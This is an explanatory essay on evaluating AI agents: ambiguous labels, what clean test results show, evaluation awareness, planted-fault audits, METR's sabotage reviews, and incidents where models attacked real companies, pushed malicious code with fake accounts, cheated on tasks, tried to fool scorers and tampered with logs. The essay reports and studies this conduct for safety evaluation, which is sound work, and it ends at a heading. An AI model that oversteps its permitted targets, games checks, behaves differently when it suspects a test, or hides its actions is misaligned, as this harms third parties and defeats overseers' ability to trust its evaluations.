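In the undecided group, 70% of people find "yes" reasonable, compared with 40% of the divided group. When people in the undecided group who accept both answers have to choose one, they split evenly, which adds 30 percentage points to each side. The two groups' forced choices are then identical, so no analysis of those choices can tell the groups apart.

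Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced choices reveal the response sets only when the task is "fully specified", meaning that raters have been told what to do if several answers seem reasonable. Adding a "maybe" option, with instructions to use it whenever both yes and no are reasonable, would meet that condition. Without that option, the forced choices give only one independent number, the share of yes answers, and two are needed to describe the response sets.

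The evaluator then has to turn the ratings of each item into a target for the judge. Each target has its own measures of agreement. For the undecided group, the options are:

| Target | Value for this item | Example of an agreement measure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Most common forced choice | No | Hit rate: how often the judge's most common answer matches |
| Shares of forced choices | Yes 40%, no 60% | KL divergence: how far the judge's shares are from the raters' |
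| Every answer that enough raters accept (here, at least half) | Yes and no | Coverage: whether the judge's answer is among them |
| Share of raters who accept each answer | Yes 70%, no 90% | Mean squared error |

The shares in the last row add up to more than 100% because raters can accept both answers. If a judge, asked repeatedly, accepts yes 50% of the time and no 90% of the time, its squared error on this item is (0.7 − 0.5)² + (0.9 − 0.9)² = 0.04.

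Guerdan and colleagues recommend this last target because it lets whoever uses the judge decide how to treat contested items. A content moderator may want to remove any comment that is toxic under some reasonable interpretation, or only the clear cases. With forced choice, the raters have already made that decision, and nobody knows on what basis.

### How two judges can change places

Suppose raters review 100 runs and agree that 20 were misconduct and 40 were acceptable. They find either label reasonable for the other 40, but choose "acceptable" when they have to pick one.

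| Runs | Response set | Forced choice | Flagged by judge A | Flagged by judge B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | Misconduct | Misconduct | 15 | 20 |
| 40 | Acceptable | Acceptable | 5 | 0 |
| 40 | Both | Acceptable | 0 | 25 |

The ranking depends on how the evaluator scores the contested runs:

| What counts as correct | Judge A | Judge B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The raters' forced choice | 90% | 75% |
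| Any answer the raters find reasonable | 90% | 100% |
| Misconduct on every contested run | 50% | 85% |

Judge A makes ten mistakes on the 60 clear runs and judge B makes none. Forced choice still ranks A higher because A happens to resolve the contested runs the same way the raters did. That would be a good reason to choose A if the evaluator wanted contested runs to pass, but nobody asked the raters what the evaluator wanted.

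### How much worse was the judge that standard validation chose?

The experiments covered 11 rating tasks and nine commercial language models. The tasks included judging whether a summary was fluent, whether a text was factually consistent and whether a comment was toxic. Guerdan and colleagues then tested how well the selected judges filtered content and estimated how common a property was. Judges selected by standard validation performed up to 31% worse than those selected using response sets.

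In an earlier version of the paper, with eight judges, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first on the toxicity task when judges were ranked by agreement with forced choices. But its decisions about which comments to filter were 30% less consistent with people's decisions than those of Mistral Small, which ranked seventh by that measure.

These figures depend on an assumption about the human raters, because the datasets contained only their forced choices. Guerdan and colleagues simulated the missing response sets with a parameter β, the probability that someone who chose the negative answer would also have accepted the positive one. They could ask the language models for both forced choices and response sets, so they measured β for each judge and tried the same range of values for people. β varied widely between judges, from 0.10 to 0.53 on the fluency of summaries.

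When β for people was below about 0.2 to 0.3, selecting judges by one version of KL divergence worked almost as well as selecting them by response sets. How much forced choices harm a real evaluation therefore depends on how often people would accept both answers, which the study didn't measure. An evaluator can find out by having people rate some items twice, once by choosing a single answer and once by marking every reasonable answer. In the simulations, 100 of these paired ratings were enough to correct the remaining forced choices and select judges almost as well as complete response sets would. Marking every reasonable answer may take raters more effort, and the method doesn't cover continuous scores, such as a rating from 1 to 100.

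### Why more labels can't settle an ambiguous instruction

*NL-PAC* (Anahtarci, 2026) proves a limit on what anyone can learn from labels when the instruction behind them has several readings. ("PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct", a mathematical framework for learning from examples.) In the paper's example, the instruction is to label comments as toxic or safe, and it doesn't mention sarcasm. "That was a brilliant move, genius" is toxic if sarcastic attacks count, and safe if only literal insults do.

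Suppose that a language model labels comments from this instruction, and a learner tries to work out the intended rule from the labels. Anahtarci assumes that the labels are "target-blind", meaning that the model would have produced the same ones whichever reading the instruction's author had in mind. The limit then follows in a few steps:

1. Let D be the share of comments on which the two readings disagree.
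2. Any label for one of these comments is wrong under at least one reading, so the learner's error rates under the two readings add up to at least D.
3. The larger of the two error rates is therefore at least D ÷ 2.
4. More labels don't help, because they would look the same under either reading.

If the readings disagree on 40% of comments, no learner can guarantee an error rate below 20%. Picking one reading by a coin toss achieves 20% on average, without using any labels. When k labels are possible for an item and nothing favours one of them, the guaranteed error on that item can't be lower than 1 − 1/k, which is a half for two labels and two-thirds for three. A grader that has only the ambiguous instruction faces the same limit, however capable it is.

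The limit is a worst case. An evaluator who has good reason to think the literal reading is 90% likely to be the intended one can follow it and expect an error of 10% × 40% = 4%, while accepting that the error will be 40% if the guess is wrong.

Anahtarci also tried to measure the limit for a real judge, a small Qwen model with 3 billion parameters. A label counted as possible if the model gave it a probability of at least 20%. Both labels were possible for 29 of 100 inputs. After an allowance for chance, this gave a minimum worst-case error of 8.4%, with 90% confidence. Two control tasks with exact rules gave zero, as they should. But a paraphrase of the moderation instruction also gave zero, because the model put nearly all its probability on one label. A model can be confident about an instruction that people find ambiguous, so a result of zero doesn't show that the instruction is clear.

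The 8.4% may not apply to the readings that people would consider, either. The calculation lets the intended label follow one reading for one comment and another for the next, whereas a person would normally apply one reading throughout. Anahtarci wrote out two such readings and tested whether the result applied to them. The test couldn't rule out that these readings departed from the model's possible labels on as many as 49% of inputs, so Anahtarci leaves the question open. The proof holds for any two readings that the labels can't distinguish, but the audit covers only one model and one prompt. To lower the limit, someone has to clarify the instruction, provide labels that reveal the intended reading, or change the model or prompt.

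### What should an evaluator do with contested runs?

One option is to impose a rule, such as "deleting any file without explicit permission is misconduct". Every run then has a right answer, different evaluators' results become comparable, and the usual corrections for judge error apply. But a rule can increase agreement by discarding something important. Harvey and colleagues interviewed a researcher who was labelling gender stereotypes in trial transcripts. The researcher's team struggled to decide whether a repeated remark counted once or several times, so it labelled longer passages to increase agreement. The count then no longer reflected repetition, although hearing a claim five times affects listeners more than hearing it once. When the dispute is about values, imposing a rule means taking a side, so the evaluator should say who chose the rule and why. An evaluator who writes the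 rule after seeing the results can also choose one that gives the answer they prefer.

Reporting the spread of opinion avoids picking a side. *Counting on Consensus* (2026) encourages researchers to publish the spread of labels alongside any agreement score, and to check whether particular groups of raters differ systematically. A reader can then tell a run that divided the raters evenly from one that almost all of them judged to be misconduct. But measuring the spread reliably takes many raters. If three out of five call a run misconduct, the share in the wider population could be from about 15% to 95%. The labels also reflect mistakes as well as opinions, and they depend on who the raters were. A manager still has to decide what to do about the run.

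Accepting any reasonable answer is fairest when the evaluator is checking a judge, because it doesn't penalise the judge for a defensible reading, but it is riskier when checking an agent. In the example with 100 runs, it would give a misconduct rate of 20%, the lowest figure the raters' views allow. An agent could exploit every loophole in its instructions and still get that figure, and lenient raters would lower it further.

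To reduce this risk, the evaluator can require a minimum share of raters to accept an action and give reasons, with a higher share for actions that are hard to reverse. The evaluator can also check whether a single reading of the instruction would permit everything the agent did. Suppose an agent treats "tidy up" as permission to delete a user's drafts, but not as a reason to remove its own failed test files. Each choice might be reasonable alone, but no consistent reading supports both. This suggests the agent chose whichever reading was convenient.

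The evaluator can also report results under each reading. Misconduct occurs in 20% of the 100 runs if contested deletions are acceptable and in 60% if they aren't. If the limit for release is 10%, the agent fails either way and nobody needs to settle the dispute. If the limit is 30%, the result depends on the reading, and the people responsible for the release can see that they have to decide whether contested deletions are acceptable. The evaluator needs to measure the judge's error rates separately for each reading, because a judge that follows the lenient reading will miss many violations of the strict one.

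Reporting each reading takes more labelling, and the number of readings grows quickly: five unclear points with two interpretations each give 32 combinations. The evaluator can report only the readings that change the conclusion, but has to choose which ones to test, and readers may quote only the figure they like. For completed runs, reporting each reading is usually better than imposing a rule, because the agent had no chance to follow a rule written afterwards. For future runs, the evaluator can put the chosen rule in both the agent's instructions and the grading guide.

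## How much does it show when tests find nothing wrong?

A developer might run an agent 300 times, find no misconduct and report that it passed. How much this shows depends on the number of runs and on how likely the tests were to catch misconduct if there was any, which is much harder to establish.

### The rule of three

Suppose that an agent fails in a share r of its runs and that the runs are independent. The chance of seeing no failures in n runs is (1 − r)ⁿ. The evaluator wants the highest rate that would still leave a 5% chance of a clean result:

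1. Set (1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05.
2. Take logarithms, which gives n × ln(1 − r) = ln 0.05, or about −3.
3. When r is small, ln(1 − r) is approximately −r, so n × r is about 3.
4. The limit is therefore r ≈ 3 ÷ n.

By the rule of three, an evaluator who sees no failures in 300 runs can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. The 95% means that a higher rate would have produced a clean result less than 5% of the time.

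Finding nothing in a small sample rules out very little. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, searched ten papers for independent verification of their central claims and found none, but the 95% interval for the share of papers with such verification still reached 27.8%. Testing alone also can't show that a system meets a very demanding standard. Navaie cites an aviation design target of less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, as an analogy, not a target for AI. By the rule of three, an engineer would need three billion hours without a failure to confirm it with 95% confidence.

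The rule assumes that the test catches every failure. If it catches only a share s of them, a run produces a flag with probability s × r, so the limit becomes 3 ÷ (n × s).

| Share of failures the test catches | Limit after 300 clean runs | Clean runs needed for a limit of 1% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 1.0% | 300 |
| 50% | 2.0% | 600 |
| 30% | 3.3% | 1,000 |
| 10% | 10% | 3,000 |

The result is also weaker if the runs are not independent. If the 300 runs cover only 30 tasks, and the agent always behaves the same way on a given task, the runs are equivalent to 30 independent ones and the limit is about 10%.

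### How far does a clean result shift the odds?

An evaluator may want to know whether a model has a particular problem, such as a hidden goal, instead of how often it fails. Bayes' rule then needs the likelihood ratio of a clean result:

likelihood ratio = (1 − sensitivity) ÷ specificity

A clean result multiplies the odds of a problem by the chance that a model with the problem passes the test, divided by the chance that a model without it passes. With a sensitivity of 0.5 and no false alarms, this ratio is 0.5 ÷ 1, so a clean result halves the odds. An evaluator who thought there was a 20% chance of a problem (odds of 0.25) should now think there is an 11% chance (odds of 0.125). A clean result can't lower the odds further at this sensitivity, because false alarms would make a model without the problem less likely to pass and bring the ratio closer to 1.

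If a test had an independent 50% chance of catching a problem each time it was run, ten clean results would divide the odds that the problem exists by about 1,000. But the test may never create the situation in which the problem appears. It would then miss the problem every time, and ten clean results would be no better evidence than one.

Uncertainty about sensitivity has a similar effect. Suppose the evaluator thinks sensitivity is equally likely to be 90% or 10%. One clean result again halves the odds, but ten independent clean results reduce them only to (0.1¹⁰ + 0.9¹⁰) ÷ 2, or about 17%, of their original value. By then, nearly all the remaining doubt comes from the possibility that the test is insensitive, and more repeats reduce it only slowly.

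### Situations the tests don't cover

Anthropic's *System Card* for its model Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) gives a clear example. The company tested an early version for 24 hours before letting staff use it widely as an agent. About a dozen assessments found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals, and the testers recommended going ahead. The worst behaviour appeared only afterwards, in real use inside the company. For example, a researcher asked the model to end one evaluation job, and it shut down similar jobs belonging to every user despite specific warnings to be careful.

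Anthropic later concluded that the check hadn't tested the model enough in long sessions, which are hard to simulate. The check had also produced too few transcripts to reveal rare behaviour. In monitoring of real coding sessions, fewer than one in a million transcripts clearly showed an early version covering up what it had done. If a behaviour occurs once in a million runs, 100,000 similar runs have about a 10% chance of including it, so a clean result reduces the odds that the model behaves this way by only about a tenth. Tests that target the behaviour can do better if the testers know what to look for.

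A model that behaves well in one test may still misbehave in a similar one. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes difficult hacking exercises in which the company planted two off-limits services. Astra never attacked them, whereas the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 55.4% of runs. OpenAI cautions that this is limited evidence about other tasks. The UK's AI Security Institute tested Astra on other simulated hacking exercises. When the instructions didn't say whether the internet was off limits, Astra took malicious actions, such as attacking external software projects, in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500.

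### Does the model suspect a test?

Astra often considered whether the institute's exercises were simulated, which researchers call evaluation awareness. This makes both its good and bad behaviour harder to interpret. Researchers look for such awareness in the reasoning a model writes before it acts and in its internal activity, which some tools can translate roughly into words.

Anthropic measured awareness in Mythos Preview from the model's internal activity. Apollo Research, an outside testing organisation, read Astra's written reasoning. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes figures for the newer Claude Mythos 5.2 from Anthropic's system card.

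| Model | Reported in | Share of test transcripts showing awareness | What counted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | About 29% | Internal signs that the model considered the possibility of a test |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 41.1%, or 50.6% at maximum reasoning effort | Written statements |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | November 2026 | 43% | Internal signs linked to a choice the model made |

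The table uses three different measures, so it doesn't show a trend. On the measure used for Mythos 5.2, three earlier Claude models ranged from 32% to 36%. Awareness seems to be much rarer in ordinary use. For Mythos Preview, it appeared in 7.6% of turns in tests and about 0.3% of turns in real coding sessions.

If runs with signs of awareness provided no evidence, an awareness rate of 29% would leave 213 useful runs out of 300 and raise the upper limit on the failure rate from 1% to 1.4%. A rate of 50.6% would raise it to 2%. This loss is fairly small if awareness is spread evenly across scenarios. But Anthropic found especially high rates in certain scenarios, such as those where the model faced shutdown or had a lot of autonomy when the stakes were high, so the 213 useful runs might include very few of the situations that matter most.

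How much a model's awareness of being tested changes its behaviour matters more than how often it is aware. Anthropic suppressed the internal signals associated with this awareness in an early version of Mythos Preview and repeated its tests. Misaligned behaviour increased moderately, mainly because the model cooperated more with harmful requests, but deception and power-seeking changed little. This is some reassurance about the original results, though Anthropic could suppress only the signals it could identify. cheema objects that the Mythos 5.2 card gives little or no estimate of the size or direction of the effect.

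The effect may also be growing. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment, which its author calls very tentative. When a line was added to one task's instructions saying that the environment measured agents' behaviour, Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%, while the previous version's fell only from 57% to 53%.

Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that OpenAI researchers compared how often six models respected warnings in a test and in roughly matched cases from real use. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. The models respected the warning in 61.3% of attempts where they correctly identified the test's purpose, but in only 22.8% where they mistook it for a test of resistance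 to malicious instructions. An evaluator therefore can't correct for awareness by assuming that models always behave worse in real use than in tests.

In Apollo's simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo nevertheless concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about its alignment in either direction, because Astra often showed awareness of being tested and testing lasted only three days.

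### Testing the tests with planted faults

Evaluators need models with known faults to estimate an assessment's sensitivity. Researchers can make such models, called "model organisms", by training each one to have a particular fault. They then ask auditors who don't know what the fault is to look for it. The share of planted faults that the auditors find is an estimate of the assessment's sensitivity.

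If auditors find nine of ten planted faults, the estimated sensitivity is 90%, with a 95% interval from about 60% to 98%. Assuming no false alarms, a clean result would then have a likelihood ratio of about 0.1. These estimates apply only to faults about as easy to find as the planted ones. If the assessment catches 30% of subtler faults, the likelihood ratio for those is 0.7, and a clean result changes the odds very little.

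METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) assesses trials, cited by Anthropic, in which researchers trained a model on fake documents to give it unusual behaviour. Both human and AI auditors detected the behaviour. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, found this unsurprising because the behaviour was broad, common and easy to trigger, and some auditors could see the training data. It considered the approach promising but thought the results revealed little about whether Anthropic would catch rarer or more sophisticated problems.

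If auditors miss an easy planted fault, that is strong evidence that their assessment is weak, but finding it doesn't show that they would catch a hard one. The test also has to cover the whole assessment process. Anthropic corrected its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Mythos Preview to clarify that adversarial testing had covered one key component of its monitoring system, not the full system. If that component catches 90% of the relevant activity that reaches it, but only half of that activity reaches it, the system catches 45%.

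### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

A model may handle millions of requests after release, so a failure too rare to appear in testing can still happen many times. Testers can estimate this risk by measuring how close the model comes to failing on each test request. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes a method by Jones and colleagues (2025) that starts from each request's "elicitation probability", the chance that it produces the behaviour when someone submits it repeatedly. The method then uses extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample, to forecast how the risk grows with the number of requests.

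Suppose the riskiest request in a typical batch of 10 has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a failure. For the riskiest in a batch of 100, the chance is one in 100,000, and for the riskiest in a batch of 1,000, it is one in 10,000. If the risk keeps rising tenfold with each tenfold increase in requests, the evaluator can forecast a 1% chance of failure for the riskiest of 100,000 requests without having seen a failure.

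Small errors in the trend become large errors in the forecast. If the risk rises fivefold at each step instead of tenfold, the figure for 100,000 requests is 0.25%, and if it rises twentyfold, it is 4%. The forecast also assumes that real requests resemble the test requests, so it doesn't account for new kinds of use. *Estimating Rare Events* proposes a method that could give more precise elicitation probabilities, but both problems would remain.

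Another approach is to generate examples of the rare behaviour and study them. *PosteriorBench* (2026) tests methods for producing realistic examples efficiently. None of the earlier training methods beat a simple baseline, which samples the model's responses until some show the behaviour and then trains a copy of the model on those. The baseline has to find the behaviour through ordinary sampling first, which takes a lot of computation if it happens once in a million responses.

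Developers can also simulate a model's release. OpenAI took 54,218 past tasks that its staff had given to its coding agent and had Astra redo the last step of each, while another model simulated the tools. A monitor flagged 34 of Astra's attempts as serious misbehaviour, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Given chance variation, Astra's count could plausibly have been anywhere from 24 to 48. The simulation was imperfect, since Astra showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of cases, compared with 0.76% in the original sessions, which came from several models. When OpenAI excluded cases where either model's reasoning mentioned a test, Astra still had 57% fewer serious flags than Sol.

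The monitor found no cases in its highest category, misbehaviour that forms part of a broader plan. By the rule of three, the rate is below about 55 per million tasks if the monitor catches every case, or about 184 per million if it catches 30%. Nobody knows what share it catches, because every flag in this category has been either a false alarm or part of an artificial test of the monitor. The limits also apply only to tasks like those of OpenAI's staff.

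### How METR weighed Anthropic's clean results

An outside evaluator can doubt a test's sensitivity and still accept the overall verdict, as METR's two rounds of review for Anthropic show. Both rounds concerned sabotage, meaning autonomous actions by a model that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. In the first, from October 2025, METR agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low. It accepted that Opus 4 was unreliable on complex tasks longer than tens of minutes, and mostly accepted that the model was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals.

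METR's main doubt was about what the tests could rule out. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4 couldn't reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks, but METR replied that recognising a test might be simple enough to need no written reasoning. The fact that Opus 4 never mentioned being tested was therefore weaker evidence than Anthropic claimed. METR still considered serious hidden misalignment unlikely, because Opus 4 had limited abilities and experience with earlier models was reassuring.

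The second round concerned Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic revised its report in response to METR's comments, so METR (2026) published reviews of both versions and recommends the one that covers the original. The review of the revised version, *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), dates from March. METR agreed with Anthropic that its assessment had found no evidence of dangerous coherent goals, but was "uncertain" about the claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from the assessment. If the model could hide them, finding no evidence would show little about whether it had them.

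METR expected models to recognise Anthropic's artificial scenarios, and Anthropic hadn't analysed in depth how this affected their behaviour. METR also knew of minor misbehaviour that the assessment had missed, which suggested it might have missed more. In METR's own tests, Opus 4.6 cheated in more than 10% of runs on one set of long programming tasks.

A survey of 16 Anthropic staff also produced an apparently clean result. Anthropic reported that none of them thought Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better tools. Five had originally answered that this was likely or already possible, but all five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up with them. METR thought the follow-up might have pressured them and recommended more rigorous tests of the model's abilities.

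METR nevertheless agreed that the risk of catastrophe was "very low but not negligible". A catastrophe would require a model to have dangerous goals and to act on them successfully despite monitoring and security. METR agreed that Opus 4.6's limitations made such action very difficult. As a made-up example, if a model had a 5% chance of having dangerous goals and, if it had them, a 1% chance of acting on them successfully, the risk would be 0.05%. If doubts about the assessment doubled the chance of dangerous goals, the risk would still be only 0.1%.

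METR added that it would have been less confident if the public hadn't already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. That record is good evidence against frequent, visible failures, but weaker evidence about sabotage whose effects would appear much later. Anthropic has since become less confident too, rating the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low rather than very low" in its assessment of the later Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. It cited newly disclosed incidents in cybersecurity tests.

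## How do evaluators decide whether a harmful act was a mistake or something worse?

The cybersecurity incidents that made Anthropic less confident differ from a clean test in that the logs show what the models did, but it is hard to work out why. If a model attacked a real company because it thought the company was fictional, as any careful agent in its position would have, the fault lies mainly in the test. If it would have attacked even knowing the company was real, it might do something similar elsewhere.

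### Four incidents and two verdicts

In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents after reviewing 141,006 test runs. Its fuller assessment in September added a fourth, and a wider search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as severe. All four happened in "capture-the-flag" exercises, where an agent must break into a fictional company's systems and retrieve a secret. The agent was told in its prompt that it had no internet access, but not which systems it could attack. A misconfiguration had left it connected to the open internet.

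| Model | What it did | How it described its targets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, then used leaked credentials to enter a security firm's database | Simulated |
| An internal research model | Attacked neighbouring systems after its own target shut down, and got into one | Part of a replica of the internet, until it recognised a real company and stopped |
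| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Attacked a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional one, and in the worst run deleted a user's account | Real, but part of the exercise |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into an outside system after accidentally cutting off its own target | Part of the exercise |

Anthropic at first mostly blamed the test. noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents* quotes it in July describing the incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". In September, Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said. It now attributed the incidents to recklessness in pursuing the task and to biased reasoning (reading evidence selectively to justify an action).

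Anthropic also gave METR wide access for an independent investigation, initially for eight weeks. METR appears to have published no findings by early December 2026. Its November report on the speed of Anthropic's research is a separate project, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*.

### What would each explanation predict?

| Explanation | What an evaluator should expect to see |
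| --- | --- |
| Reasonable false belief | The model weighs the evidence as a careful reader with the same information would, and stops when it points to a real target. |
| Carelessness | The model doesn't check, but stops once someone points out the problem. |
| Pursuit of the task regardless of rules | The model notices warning signs and carries on unless something blocks it or firmly tells it to stop. |
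| Knowing misconduct | The model recognises that the target is real and off limits, attacks it anyway, and may hide what it did. |

Evidence supports whichever explanation makes that evidence more probable. More than one explanation can apply to the same run. For example, a model might start with a reasonable belief and then hold on to it carelessly.

### What the model wrote while it worked

Mythos 5's written reasoning is the best evidence that it made an honest mistake. In 72% of cases it described the latest output as part of the simulation, and in 27% it didn't address whether the output was real. It clearly recognised a sign of the real internet only three times. After one of these, it wrote that uploading the package to the real repository would not be okay, then decided that it was probably in a simulation.

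Anthropic showed the same outputs, one at a time, to separate copies of Mythos 5 without the earlier context. The copies judged that 79% came from real systems, so the model could recognise the signs. But this comparison exaggerates the bias, because the copies hadn't read the prompt that ruled out internet access. Suppose that prompt justified 99% confidence in a simulation, and each sign was ten times as likely on a real network as in a simulation. One sign would raise the probability of a real network from 1% to only 9%. Two independent signs would raise it to 50%, and three to 91%. A careful agent could dismiss the first sign but not a long series of them, unless it had good reason to expect a simulation realistic enough to produce them all.

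METR's *Progress Report* (2026) found that the most advanced models relied on written reasoning for hard tasks, which makes a long hidden plan difficult to carry out. A bias or a brief doubt might still influence a model without appearing in that reasoning. Anthropic therefore translated Mythos 5's internal activity into words at 234 actions where its reasoning called the environment simulated. For 44 of them, the translation indicated that the environment was real. The translation tool can invent things, so Anthropic treats the result as weak evidence.

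Other experiments compared what Mythos 5 said with what it did. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examined a separate incident during a test at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). In simulated versions of that test, Mythos 5 often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. It also gave invalid reasons for concluding that its targets were simulated. The researchers found similar but less prominent results in models from other companies.

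Written reasoning can also mislead a judge. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the reasoning and about 50% when it couldn't, because the reasoning's claims about a simulation led it to classify the attack as allowed. But the same monitor caught the internal research model only because that model's reasoning mentioned the harm, so removing the reasoning isn't always better. It is safer to judge a run both with and without the reasoning, and investigate any difference.

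### What the model did after a warning sign

An agent with a reasonable false belief should check it when doubts arise, so how thoroughly it checked helps to separate a careful mistake from a careless one. The internal research model wrote about 50,000 tokens (roughly, pieces of words) while testing whether its internet was real, although it reached the wrong answer. Mythos 5 never tested this systematically. Opus 4.7 knew its target was real but questioned its permission to attack in only 1.5% of reruns.

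A single good decision can be luck. The internal research model stopped its attack when it recognised a real company, but when Anthropic reran that moment, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If each further ten actions carried an independent 5.5% chance of backing off, the model would stop within 100 actions about 43% of the time, but if the chances were strongly correlated, it might never stop. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to true.

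A model can also carry on because it has no way to quit. The early version of Opus 4.6 tried to abandon its task eight times, but the command didn't work. When Anthropic gave the internal research model a way to quit without penalty, the model always quit within four turns of losing its target. It quit within ten turns only 40% of the time when it was given the same option after it had begun debating whether the internet was real.

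### Whether it hid anything

An agent is more likely to hide evidence if it knows that it is breaking a rule. Anthropic found no attempt to hide evidence in its four incidents. This counts somewhat against knowing misconduct, but a reckless agent may also see no reason to hide anything, and successful concealment would be hard to detect.

It also matters whom the agent deceived. In the AISI incident, UK AISI found unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, nine of them by Mythos 5. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that in the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. This was plainly deceptive towards the maintainer, but an agent that thought the maintainer was a character in the exercise might do the same without trying to deceive its evaluators.

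An attempt to alter records is harder to explain as an innocent mistake. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises an inquiry into OpenAI agents that hacked the AI company Hugging Face. The agents spent days trying to trick an automated scorer into accepting cheats, and they also tried to tamper with logs. An agent that thought its solution was legitimate would have little reason to do this. But trying to fool a scorer doesn't show that the agents wanted to escape human control.

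### What it said when questioned later

Anthropic also stopped the recorded runs at various points and questioned the models. Opus 4.7 said yes 75% of the time when asked whether it had permission to access the real company's system. When asked who had given that permission and whether it covered a real company's live system, it always answered that it had none. This is consistent with carelessness, since the model could find the right answer once asked about the details, although the second question also hinted at the answer.

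Soon after Mythos 5 committed to publishing the package, it acknowledged a possible effect on real systems in up to 88% of its answers. By the time it published the package, it almost never did. The early answers suggest that it may have knowingly taken a risk, while the later ones suggest that its own progress had biased its reading of the evidence.

A model's answers about its own actions are a poor guide to motive because they depend on how the evaluator asks. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13% of its ordinary answers and in 27% of its answers when it was promised that the operators wouldn't read them. Anthropic takes this as a sign that the model suppresses its concerns in front of people, but a promise of privacy might also suggest to the model that a confession is expected. When Anthropic asked Mythos 5 why it was continuing despite a risk it had just admitted, the model withdrew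 the admission 56% of the time and stopped or scaled back only 7% of the time. Its contradictory answers can't all be honest reports of what it believed, and an evaluator can't tell from the answers alone which ones were.

### Reruns with one fact changed

A rerun can test what an action depends on without relying on the model's account of itself. Anthropic edited one piece of evidence in a transcript and let the model continue from there. For Opus 4.7, the results separate a mistake about reality from a mistake about permission:

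| Change to the transcript | Reruns in which Opus 4.7 engaged the real system |
| --- | --- |
| None | 69% |
| A record showing that the company had existed for years | 67% |
| A notice on the company's system forbidding access | 23%, nearly all of it only reading |
| A note from the operator forbidding access | 0% |

Mythos 5 behaved differently. When it was given stronger evidence of a real network just before it committed to its plan, the share of reruns in which it said the target might be real rose from 11% to 88%, but it still went outside the exercise in about 45% of reruns, as before. An explicit statement that the host was on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by its original route, although in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated way to do so. A model that reasonably but wrongly believed the target was simulated should have changed course before it needed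 the explicit statement, and one completely indifferent to real harm should have carried on even after it.

AISI's experiments are less reassuring. The researchers repeatedly edited a summary of the run to say that the maintainer was a real person unconnected to the test, but The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* reports that the attack rate didn't fall. The position of the warning may explain part of the difference. In Anthropic's reruns, a reminder of the task's limits made Mythos 5 stop immediately 90% of the time when it was the last thing the model read, but only 40% of the time when it came three turns earlier.

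Evaluators can replay the same moment with other models to see how much of the behaviour the situation alone explains. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 began the attack on the software project in 83% of Anthropic's replays from one point, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. This suggests that the situation alone doesn't excuse the attack, though the comparison is imperfect because the other models were continuing from actions they hadn't chosen.

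Inserting even a neutral sentence into the internal research model's reasoning raised its rate of backing off from 5.5% to 14%, so evaluators need to compare other edits with a neutral one. An edited transcript may also contain earlier harmful actions that make the next one more likely. To avoid this, Anthropic ran a similar exercise from the beginning in a simulated environment. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. But in every run where a model did so, it had said, correctly this time, that something in the environment was fake.

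According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behave better because of better training or because they are aware of being tested. The latest figures fit both explanations. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside its test environment in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5, but Mythos 5.2 also suspects tests more often than earlier Claude models did.

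Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating harmful behaviour as important evidence even when the model says it is in a simulation. That seems right, because a model that wrongly dismisses signs that a situation is real will also do harm outside a test. The model's claim is relevant to whether it knowingly caused harm, but it doesn't make the behaviour safe.

### How confident was Anthropic?

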